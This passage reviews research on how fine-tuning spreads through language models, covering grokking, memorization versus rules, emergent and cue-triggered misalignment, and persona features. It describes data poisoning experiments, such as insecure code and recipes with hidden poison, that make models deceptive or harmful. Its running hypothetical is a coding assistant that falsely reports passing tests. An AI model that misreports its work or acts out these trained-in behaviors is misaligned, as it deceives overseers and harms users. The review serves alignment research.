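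Experiments with small networks confirm that learned features shape the spread. In *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, He and Su (2019) trained networks to separate two classes of points on intertwined shapes. They then compared the distance between two points with how much a training step on one changed the output on the other. The correlations were −0.97 and −0.92 on two datasets, so outputs generally changed more at nearby points than at distant ones. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14. *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (2020) adds that the pattern is absent in untrained networks and becomes pronounced only after several passes through the data.

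Fine-tuning a large language model may be closer to the linear case than the network's depth suggests, because pre-training has already built the features and fine-tuning may barely change them. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word, fine-tuning often behaved like training a linear model on fixed gradient features. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights keeps fine-tuning close to linear, though it may not stay close without the penalty.

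An insertion test may reveal something about how a model stores a behavior from pre-training, because that behavior may have helped shape the features that affect the spread. A brief, nearly linear fine-tune would leave the features almost unchanged, so retraining a behavior learned that way should give about the same spread whether the model stored it as a rule or as a set of cases.

Earlier fine-tuning can leave a trace in a model that its behavior does not show. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models with 2 to 8 billion weights towards a behavior, then away from it, then towards it again. They began the last stage from versions that scored close to the original model. Models trained longer in the first stage relearned faster, whether the behavior was safe answers, emergent misalignment or the sentiment of film reviews. Huang and colleagues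 warn developers not to audit a model by its behavior alone. Unlike retraining in the linear model, their result depends on what the model has stored, but the faster relearning could come from either a strengthened rule or many half-forgotten cases.

Longer training can reverse the direction of the spread. Ren describes fine-tuning models with roughly 0.4 to 3 billion weights on 5,000 prompts and replies, while tracking the probability of other possible replies to 500 of the prompts. Rephrased versions of the training reply became more likely at first and less likely later. Their similarity to the training reply raised their probability, but because probabilities must add up to one, the training reply's own gains lowered the probability of every alternative. The effect of similarity weakened as the model came to predict the training reply well. Scrambled, ungrammatical replies got almost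 no increase from similarity and became steadily less likely.

One group of replies, those that belonged to other prompts in the training set, became more likely throughout training. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts from another. In the company's case, a rephrased version of the honest billing report could become more likely early in training and less likely by the end. Two engineers who tested the assistant at different times could then disagree about whether the correction had spread to the rephrased version.

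## Tests on models whose stored solution is known

A method that uses the spread of a change to judge how a coding assistant stores its habits should first work on a network whose solution researchers have already read from its weights. The best-studied networks of this kind do clock arithmetic. Addition modulo 113, for example, works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7.

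### From stored cases to a rule

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs). This delayed generalization, which Power and colleagues had reported in 2022, is called *grokking*. In these experiments it occurred only with weight decay or something similar. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which favors solutions that work with small weights.

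The finished network treats each number as an angle. For a fixed whole number $k$, the frequency, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi k a/113$. The network adds the angles of $a$ and $b$ using trigonometric identities and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. One frequency alone separates the answers poorly. With $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network adds up five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

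Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights, then tested their interpretation by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also removed the five frequencies at many points during training and measured the loss on the *training* pairs. Up to epoch 1,400, the network was fitting those pairs without the frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing them raised the training loss more and more, though the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the memorized solution.

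So the network can keep giving the same correct answer to a training pair while changing from recalling a stored case at epoch 1,000 to applying the general rule at epoch 14,000. The removal test detects this change thousands of epochs before test accuracy does. But it requires knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues had found by reverse-engineering the fully trained network.

Modular addition is still a standard test bed. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) followed 20 networks trained on addition modulo 31. Over a stretch of training they had chosen in advance, training accuracy stayed at 100% and training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a new output layer to each network's hidden features, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% on unseen pairs more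 than 3,000 updates before the network did, so the features needed for the rule were present while the network was still getting unseen pairs wrong.

Other later results make the change look less clear-cut. Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, compared transformers shortly before and after they generalized. Removing a fixed set of frequencies did more damage after the change than before it, by 2.79 bits per unseen example and 1.09 bits per training example. (Losing one bit halves the probability of the right answer.) The increase may have been smaller for training examples because the networks still had them partly memorized. Yang also looked for a handover from one part of the network that memorizes to another that applies the rule, and found none. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) similarly reports that transformers that combine facts followed identical reasoning paths whether or not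 they had grokked.

Even in the memorizing stage, a stored case can affect an input that resembles it. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), networks that had memorized 100 + 20 also got 20 + 100 right, but failed on pairs that were new in both orders. The general method that a network learns later can also vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier evidence that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition, so findings about one network may not hold for another.

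### A rule and stored cases in one network

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, made networks learn a rule and memorize random answers at the same time. They trained the networks on addition modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs, and replaced the answers to 35% of the training pairs with random ones. A network can only memorize these answers, because no rule predicts them. Without weight decay, a network with 500 hidden units learned nearly all the random answers and still got nearly all unseen pairs right.

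The rule in this network also uses waves, so Doshi and colleagues could score each hidden unit by how far its weights concentrate on one frequency. If $s_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in a unit's weights, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_k s_k^4}{\left(\sum_k s_k^2\right)^2}.$$

It equals 1 if a single frequency has all the strength and 1/97 if the strength is spread evenly. They then deleted units one at a time, in order of this score:

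| Units deleted first | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Training pairs with correct answers | Training pairs with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least periodic | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Most periodic | Falls | Falls | Stays high |

This removal test is unusually clean. The network could have stored the correctly labeled training pairs too, but the removal affected its answers on them in the same way as its answers on the unseen pairs, so it was evidently answering them by the rule.

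Stored cases are not always so easy to separate from the rule. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer on four-digit addition with 5% wrong answers. The network first gave the correct sums for the mislabeled examples, though it had never seen those sums, and only later switched to the wrong answers in the training data. Even then it went on computing the correct sum. When Du and colleagues decoded the second layer, they could read the correct first digit for about half of the mislabeled examples. By the final layer, the memorized digit had almost entirely replaced it.

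In a second task, an eight-layer network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the network's internal activity, the network became substantially worse at giving the wrong answers it had memorized, even though a model doesn't need to work out who the mentor is to give a memorized answer. The effect was larger on answers that the network had to work out.

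The difference from Doshi's result may come from depth. A network with one hidden layer has little opportunity to compute the right answer first and then override it. Either way, if removing a shared computation damages a behavior, that does not prove the behavior follows a general rule. For example, if engineers disabled whatever the assistant uses to read test logs and it made fewer false reports, those reports could still be stored cases that depend on reading the log.

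Changes to a model with a general solution also don't always spread widely. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, took image classifiers saved before and after grokking and made them forget some of their training pictures. The later versions forgot more selectively, and their gradients for the pictures to forget were less aligned with those for the pictures to keep. However, nobody has read these classifiers' solutions from their weights, and the forgetting sometimes went too far. One grokked network got only 3.7% of the forgotten pictures right, against 25.1% for its earlier version. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, so the method had taught the network to avoid the right answer instead of only removing the pictures' influence.

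### Withholding a square of examples

Hu and colleagues removed training data to test whether transformers do arithmetic from cases, and concluded that they do. They used five tasks: ordinary addition, addition modulo 113, addition in base 9, the function $a + 2b + 3$, and puzzles that ask how many rabbits and chickens are on a farm, given the number of heads and legs. For ordinary addition, the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 can be arranged in a grid of 10,000. They withheld a square of 441 sums from the middle of the grid and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, on the rest.

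When Hu and colleagues instead trained GPT-2 on a random 70% of the examples, it got all the others right on every task. When they withheld the square, GPT-2 trained on more than 95% of the examples, yet it failed inside the square except near the edges. They call these failures "holes". The holes appeared wherever they placed the square, but disappeared when they shrank its side from 20 to 10.

Training the model to write out the column addition changed which sums it got wrong but did not eliminate the errors. To add 47 and 48, the model has to work out 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. That step never appeared in its training data, and the model failed. It could add 42 and 43, which needs no carry.

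The results are less clear for larger models with more pre-training. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on base-9 addition, had no obvious hole, but one appeared when the researchers wrote the digits as letters from A to I. GPT-3.5 got 97.5% of a withheld square right, compared with almost 100% under a random split, although the square contained 18.5% of the examples. Hu and colleagues treat even this small gap as a sign of reasoning from cases, and suggest that stronger models can draw on more distant cases. But if distant cases are allowed, hardly any result could count against their explanation, and an imperfect rule explains the 97.5% at least as well.

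These findings seem to contradict the grokking results, so Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment in that setting. Other researchers had found that transformers learn the angle method for addition modulo 59 from a random 80% of the pairs. Hu and colleagues kept the same settings but withheld a 16-by-16 square of pairs and trained five networks on the remaining 92%. The networks still failed on the withheld square.

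The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if we separate the solution a trained network already has from the solutions new networks learn. Nanda's and Doshi's groups tested the first by altering trained networks. Hu and colleagues trained new networks on different data, which can lead to a different solution. A hole is good evidence that the network trained without the square has no rule that covers it, but it is little evidence about how a network trained on random pairs answers the same questions. Removing five frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' network reduced its performance to chance, which would be hard to explain if the network were looking up neighboring sums.

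Counterfactual memorization has the same limitation, since it also compares models trained on different data. A network may need certain examples to learn a rule but not to apply it afterward. If the company retrained its assistant without the billing sessions and the false reports stopped, the company would know that those sessions helped cause the behavior, but not whether the original assistant had stored them or learned a rule from them.

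Some of the tension remains because the angle method, when properly learned, treats every pair alike. A network with a hole must therefore have either a faulty version of that method or a different solution. Examining its weights would show which it has.

### Removing the weights that few examples use

Nanda and colleagues read the whole solution of a tiny model from its weights, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried a removal test that doesn't require it. The test uses *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Moving them in a high-curvature direction soon makes the model much worse, while moving them in a flat one hardly affects its performance.

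A single memorized example tends to have very high curvature in a few directions. But these directions differ from one example to the next, so they look flat in an average over many examples. Imagine 1,000 examples and a direction that affects only one of them, with a curvature of 100. Its average curvature is 0.1. A direction that affects all 1,000 with a curvature of just 1 has an average of 1, ten times as high. Merullo and colleagues therefore expect shared computations in the directions with high average curvature and stored cases in the flat ones. They proceed in four steps:

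1. They run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each weight matrix $W$ that they examine, they record the activations coming in and the gradients of the loss on the output side.
2. From these records they calculate the main directions of the inputs, $v_j$, and of the output gradients, $u_i$, with a strength for each, $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$.
3. They rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$, and estimate the curvature of each component as $\lambda_i \mu_j$. (This is an approximation called K-FAC, which some influence functions also use.)
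4. They keep the components with the highest curvature until these make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The first test of the method used image classifiers trained with random labels on 10% of the pictures, so part of what they had memorized was known. The edit reduced the share of these random labels that a classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share of the same pictures that it labeled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. This is roughly what one would expect if the classifier had also learned a general rule, which the memorized labels overrode.

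The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of three late layers and kept 60% of the curvature. Before the edit, the model could recite the next 48 tokens of almost every passage in a set of memorized training texts. Afterwards it could do so for 3.4% of them, and it still recited 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. A rival method, which uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to remove, did nearly as well on texts like those in its list (6.0%), but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. The curvature edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

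Other abilities fell by very different amounts:

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and math problems | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Among facts, accuracy fell most on the rare ones. It dropped by 78% for company chief executives but hardly changed for common facts such as a country's largest city. This fits the idea that the flat directions contain isolated stored cases.

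Arithmetic is harder to explain, because adding numbers seems to be a clear case of following a rule. On a problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues also found that arithmetic problems, like memorized passages, activate the flat directions more strongly than ordinary text does. Their two possible explanations are that a model of this size has memorized many sums, or that exact calculation needs directions that the model uses for little else.

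Merullo and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, and they warn that rarely used directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure instead of memorized material. The angle method, for example, is a general rule that works for every pair of numbers, but it would be useless for nearly all the text on which they measured curvature. Averaged over that text, its directions could look as flat as those of a stored quotation, and the edit might delete both. This is a real possibility, since they cite evidence that language models do use trigonometry to add.

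Average curvature depends on how often a computation occurs in the text used to measure it and on how many different inputs share that computation. Closing messages about failed tests are rare in general text, so the edit might remove the assistant's false reports whether they came from a rule or from stored sessions. Measuring curvature on varied logs of failing tests would be fairer, because a rule that covers all of them should then have high curvature and survive the edit.

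## Training on narrow data and testing far from it

With large language models, researchers often rely on insertion tests, in which they train a model on narrow data and then question it about something else. If those answers change too, the model may have learned a general rule from the data, or the training may only have strengthened a rule it already had.

### Acting on what the data imply

Out-of-context generalization occurs when a model's behavior follows from training data that contain no examples of that behavior and are not in the prompt. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. They described one, Pangolin, as answering in German, but included no examples of its answers in the training data. They then gave the model Pangolin's name and a question in English, and checked whether it replied in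 German.

When the training data held 300 copies of each description, the model behaved like the named chatbot at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, the figure rose to 17%. Even the smallest models learned to repeat the descriptions in response to new prompts, but they were worse at acting on them. So a model can recite a sentence on request without the sentence affecting what it does. These models are very old now, but the advantage of paraphrases fits the linear model, in which varied examples change a shared weight much more than one repeated example does.

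Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, left out the descriptions too. They gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names such as "City 50337". Every training example asked for the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one, such as the distance from City 50337 to Sydney (16,900 km). The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no close neighbor would reveal the answer, and the researchers added random error to the distances so that they would not match figures from pre-training. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with its own code names, on 25,225 examples (5,045 per city).

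The models estimated distances to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. When asked which city a code name stood for, they answered correctly 56% of the time. They also gave the right local food a 57% probability when the alternatives came from neighboring countries. These right answers became less likely when the question named a different coded city, so the models were not just guessing famous places.

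A single distance from Sydney fits every point on a large circle around it, so the models must have combined many examples to learn that City 50337 is Paris. Treutlein and colleagues think it unlikely that the models stored thousands of distances and worked out the city only when asked, because GPT-3.5 failed at the task when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt. This argument is reasonable, but 200 is a small share of the 5,045 examples.

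The models did worse at estimating distances to cities within 2,000 km of the coded one, which should be no harder for a model that knows City 50337 is Paris and where Paris is. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble writing distances unlike those in the training data. If so, the models could name the city in situations far from training, but their distance estimates stayed similar to those in the training examples.

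In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues applied this method to a model's own behavior. They trained models on examples that consistently chose the risky option or consistently chose the safe one, without labeling the options as risky or safe. Afterwards, the models could describe themselves as risk-taking or cautious. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the task with Google's Gemma 3 12B to see what the training had changed. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

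The addition pushed the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction on a training example as on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A single fixed push, called a steering vector, worked at least as well when the researchers trained it directly. They suggest that the model already had a representation of risk or caution that many of its abilities drew on, and that fine-tuning activated it. The general rule would then come from pre-training, and the fine-tuning data would only teach the model to activate it. A result from a related task with code-named math functions fits this explanation less well. Repeated training runs produced quite different vectors for the same function, so there may be several ways to produce the behavior rather than one existing representation to activate.

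### Insecure code and harmful answers

Training on narrow data can also cause harmful behavior far from that data, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked the model free-form questions unrelated to programming, and it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. Coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the experimenters had fixed in advance.

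Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on nearly identical insecure code mostly did not when the user had asked for it for a security course. If wording alone determined how far the effect spread, it should have spread about equally with and without the security-course request. The difference presumably comes from what the request implies about why the assistant wrote bad code.

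Nadaf looked for this difference in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly further towards harmful answers than the first step on the security-course version. But the gap was only about 7% of the push they shared, and a step on ordinary harmless chat pushed it further than either. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, compared with 4.5–8.0% for the security-course version. So the control that worked in GPT-4o failed here, though misalignment was weak in all these models.

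Betley and colleagues also experimented with base models, which have had no training as assistants. When the training data labeled the author of the insecure code "Assistant", the probability of a misaligned answer from the assistant was 58.2%, compared with 5.6% when the label was "User_2". For secure code, the figures were 2.6% and 1.6%. The model may have learned something about the assistant as a character, or using the same label in both may have made the test prompts more like the training data.

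### A character already in the model

The best-known explanation comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They first showed that training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects made it broadly misaligned, just as training on insecure code did. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the standard one, which is evidence against the idea that the narrow training merely erased safety training.

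To look for the cause of the misalignment, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match a recognizable topic or tone. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad data. They strengthened each one in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned models. Ten features had especially strong control over misaligned answers. The strongest is active mainly on speech by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm.

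Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pre-training, including bad ones. Training on bad advice then strengthens a character who gives such advice, because this makes the training text more likely and so lowers the loss. The same character would also recommend crimes, so the model starts doing that too. Reinforcement learning had the same effect, even though it gives the model only a score for each answer and no text to copy. They take this as a sign that the harmful behavior was already in the model and easy to find.

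The effect was also easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it on a similar number of correct answers about health reduced the rate to 0.5%. However, the model corrected with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Reducing the broad harm therefore does not necessarily remove the narrow habit. Similarly, a correction might stop the coding assistant from deceiving people in general, but not from writing some of its false test reports.

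Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been behaving well.

Nadaf found signs of such a character before any training on bad data. He gave the model the same response twice, first after an instruction that presented the speaker as reckless and then after one that presented the speaker as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity lay in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding Nadaf's directions to the model without fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

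This is good evidence that the directions can produce harm, but the removal result is harder to interpret. Removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so it may have worked by blocking learning from that data altogether. The result doesn't show that a model could learn to give one kind of bad advice and stay well behaved otherwise.

### Transfer by task and difficulty

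A rival account puts more weight on the data. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that how far the effects of harmful examples spread depends on the structure of the data and on how difficult the task is for the model.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They trained a model on harmful answers from one of the twelve combinations and tested it on all twelve. Harm spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. Prompts also differed in how much room they left for a harmful answer that still made sense. A question about a risky investment leaves plenty of room,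 but a request to summarize a passage of math leaves very little.

Writing a closing message is the same task on every software project. On this account, if the assistant learned to misreport test results on the billing project, the habit should spread easily to the game and the weather site, but less to a different task, such as reviewing someone else's code.

Askin and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or last item of a sequence, and neither was harmful. They trained the network to give one kind of answer everywhere, then retrained it to give the other kind for one task in one subject. The switch spread to other subjects, and spread further for tasks the network had learned well. They suggest that a well-learned task relies on computations shared across subjects, while a poorly learned one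 relies on separate habits for each. If they are right, a change that spreads widely would be a sign of a general rule, as the proposed test assumes, but the pattern comes from only six tasks.

Earlier training also affected how often the switch spread. For the hardest task, the switch appeared in about 7% of answers in other subjects when a third of the pre-training examples had used the alternative answer, and in about 15% when all of them had. For the easiest task, the share of such examples made little difference.

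This network had no harmful character to imitate, so a behavior can spread widely without one. But the spread weakened sharply when the task changed. GPT-4o's behavior spread from writing code to giving opinions about dictators, which changes both the task and the subject. The data account explains which prompts are more at risk, but it explains the spread from code to opinions less well.

When Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned models on good answers, almost any combination of task and subject reduced harmful answers to nearly zero, whichever task had caused the problem. This is also hard to explain if similarity of task is the main influence, because corrections using the same task should then have worked much better than the rest. The models behaved more as if they were returning to a state that their original safety training had firmly established.

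The visible content of the training data can't explain everything either. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Askin and colleagues trained students to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities for each token of a text, and varied which model had written the text. When the teacher had learned to give harmful medical tutoring, about 75% of the student's medical advice was harmful, whichever model had written the text. The figure was about 21% when the teacher had learned to write harmful sports summaries.

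### Created or strengthened

If narrow training mostly strengthens something already in the model, the model's state before that training should help predict where harm will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested this on Qwen models with 32 billion weights in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Before any narrow training, they recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question without an answer. They then fine-tuned the model on insecure code or risky financial advice, and used a simple statistical method to predict from the earlier activity how well it would behave on each question.

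The predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation between questions. They worked even with activity from the pre-trained model, which had no training as an assistant. On the two larger sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of the misaligned models had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the pre-trained model. Some of the harm may therefore be a return of behavior the model had before it was trained as an assistant.

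The prediction alone does not show what in the earlier activity mattered. It could be an existing harmful tendency, or closeness to the training data, as in the distances Li and colleagues measured. Or some questions may leave more room for a harmful answer in any model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model's earlier state cannot explain everything, because different narrow datasets made the same model go wrong on different questions.

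They also looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate (the step size) changed during training on risky financial advice. Among runs that fitted the training data equally well, none behaved much better than the others on other topics. On the larger sets of questions, the biggest difference was only 2 to 5 points out of 100. A model could presumably learn to give bad advice only about money, but ordinary fine-tuning did not produce such a model.

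It is more likely, then, that narrow training mainly strengthens computations that pre-training has already built. Examples of insecure code contain nothing about dictators, so the content of those answers must come from somewhere else. The training also adds something new, since the model can keep writing insecure code after its broadly harmful behavior is gone. We can learn a good deal from an insertion test like this about how the existing model is organized, but much less about how it stores the inserted examples.

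### What the rates measure

These arguments depend on counts of harmful answers, which can change a lot with the scoring method. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different judge models and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two kinds of odd but harmless data. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular artistic tastes, and 4.52% after training on toilet humor and the like. A rate of 5% after training on harmful data might therefore have nothing to do with the data being harmful. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's reasoning or its earlier safety training, and a judge may then mistake lost ability for misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect after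 training on chemistry answers from a public website. Even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though the least popular ones caused more.

A quick recovery may also reflect a superficial feature of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, training on 40 good financial answers seemed to cure the model, but the result was misleading because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. The corrections that worked on GPT-4o with about 120 examples should also be checked for superficial differences like this.

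*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called EMERGE to deal with such problems. It measures eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It has 3,202 test items and leaves out any that share a subject with the training data. Twelve of the thirteen harmful datasets have a benign control with the same prompts and good answers. Separate tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions show whether the model has lost ability.

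If a model shows a behavior at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A model that deceived in 50% of its answers before training and in 75% afterwards would score 0.5.

Across eight open-weight models, the benign controls scored close to zero, so the higher scores came from the harmful answers rather than from the prompts or fine-tuning itself. However, these controls used ordinary good answers, not odd ones like those Gupta and colleagues tried. Average scores for the harmful datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on the ability tests, so part of its score may reflect lost ability. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much and was only moderately misaligned, and the other six models changed by less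 than 2 points. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored so low because of its unusual design, which kept the LoRA training from changing much of the network.

Most studies still report a single misalignment rate on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate tracks the overall amount of misalignment fairly well but often doesn't show which behaviors have changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and the judges were language models, so small differences may not replicate.

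The varied profiles are hard to explain with a single evil character. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice to users. The active features also differed. A feature for sarcasm in fiction, for example, was more active in models trained on obviously bad advice, which also gave more absurd answers. If there are characters in the model, narrow training seems to strengthen a mixture of them that depends on the data.

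Domingues and colleagues trained models on insecure code, the dataset that started this research. The models' average score was 0.00 on the usual eight questions but 0.18 for discrimination. Someone who used only those eight questions would have concluded that the training had not spread at all, and could also have missed any harmful behavior that appears only in response to a cue.

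## Behaviors that appear only with certain cues

A model can answer all eight standard questions well and still give harmful answers when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves in baked cod, and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, then asked it each standard question in two versions, one ordinary and one that mentioned fish or the sea.

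None of the ordinary versions drew a misaligned answer. But 4.3% of answers were misaligned when the user asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 8.7% when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% when the user asked about guests at a seafood dinner. The cue is not always necessary, because GPT-4.1 also gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary versions.

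Dubiński and colleagues also varied the mixture of insecure code and harmless chat described at the start, where the cue is a request for answers in the form of a Python string. As the share of insecure code rose from 20% to 90%, the average rate of misaligned answers with the cue rose only from 22.3% to 25.0% in GPT-4o, and from 31.2% to 43.3% in GPT-4.1. Without the cue, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even with 90% insecure code. Other reminders of programming also triggered misaligned answers, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The rate did not rise consistently on every question. When GPT-4o was asked what it would wish for, adding more insecure code sometimes made misaligned answers rarer.

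Harmless training after the harmful training left a similar but much weaker pattern. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 0.41% of its answers with the code format were misaligned, which is only about ten in 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, so it is probably real. In the original experiments with insecure code, code-like prompts produced misaligned answers about 65% of the time, so the harmless training evidently removed most of the problem.

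They also retested the models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a security course. GPT-4.1 still behaved well on the ordinary questions, but when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The legitimate reason for the insecure code seems to have prevented broad harm in GPT-4o, but in GPT-4.1 it seems to have partly become a cue for misaligned answers.

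A benchmark can miss the cues that trigger a behavior because of how its test items are chosen. Domingues and colleagues leave out items that share a subject with the training data, but those items may be the most likely to contain a cue.

### Between a stored case and a general rule

The poisonous recipes contain no advice about making money, so the model's harmful answers on that subject go beyond the training examples, as they would if it had learned a general rule. But the answers also depend on a feature of those examples, as memorized behavior would. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training lowers the loss both by changing how the model behaves everywhere and by tying the behavior to features of the context.

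A linear model like the earlier ones shows how this could happen. Suppose every prompt has a general feature equal to 1, and prompts about fish also have a fish feature equal to 1. The score for a harmful answer is the sum of the weights on the features present. Both weights start at zero, and the target score in training is 1 for poisonous recipes and 0 for safe ones.

| Training data | General weight | Fish weight | Score on an ordinary prompt | Score on a fish prompt |
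|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Poisonous fish recipes mixed with safe recipes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poisonous fish recipes, then safe recipes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

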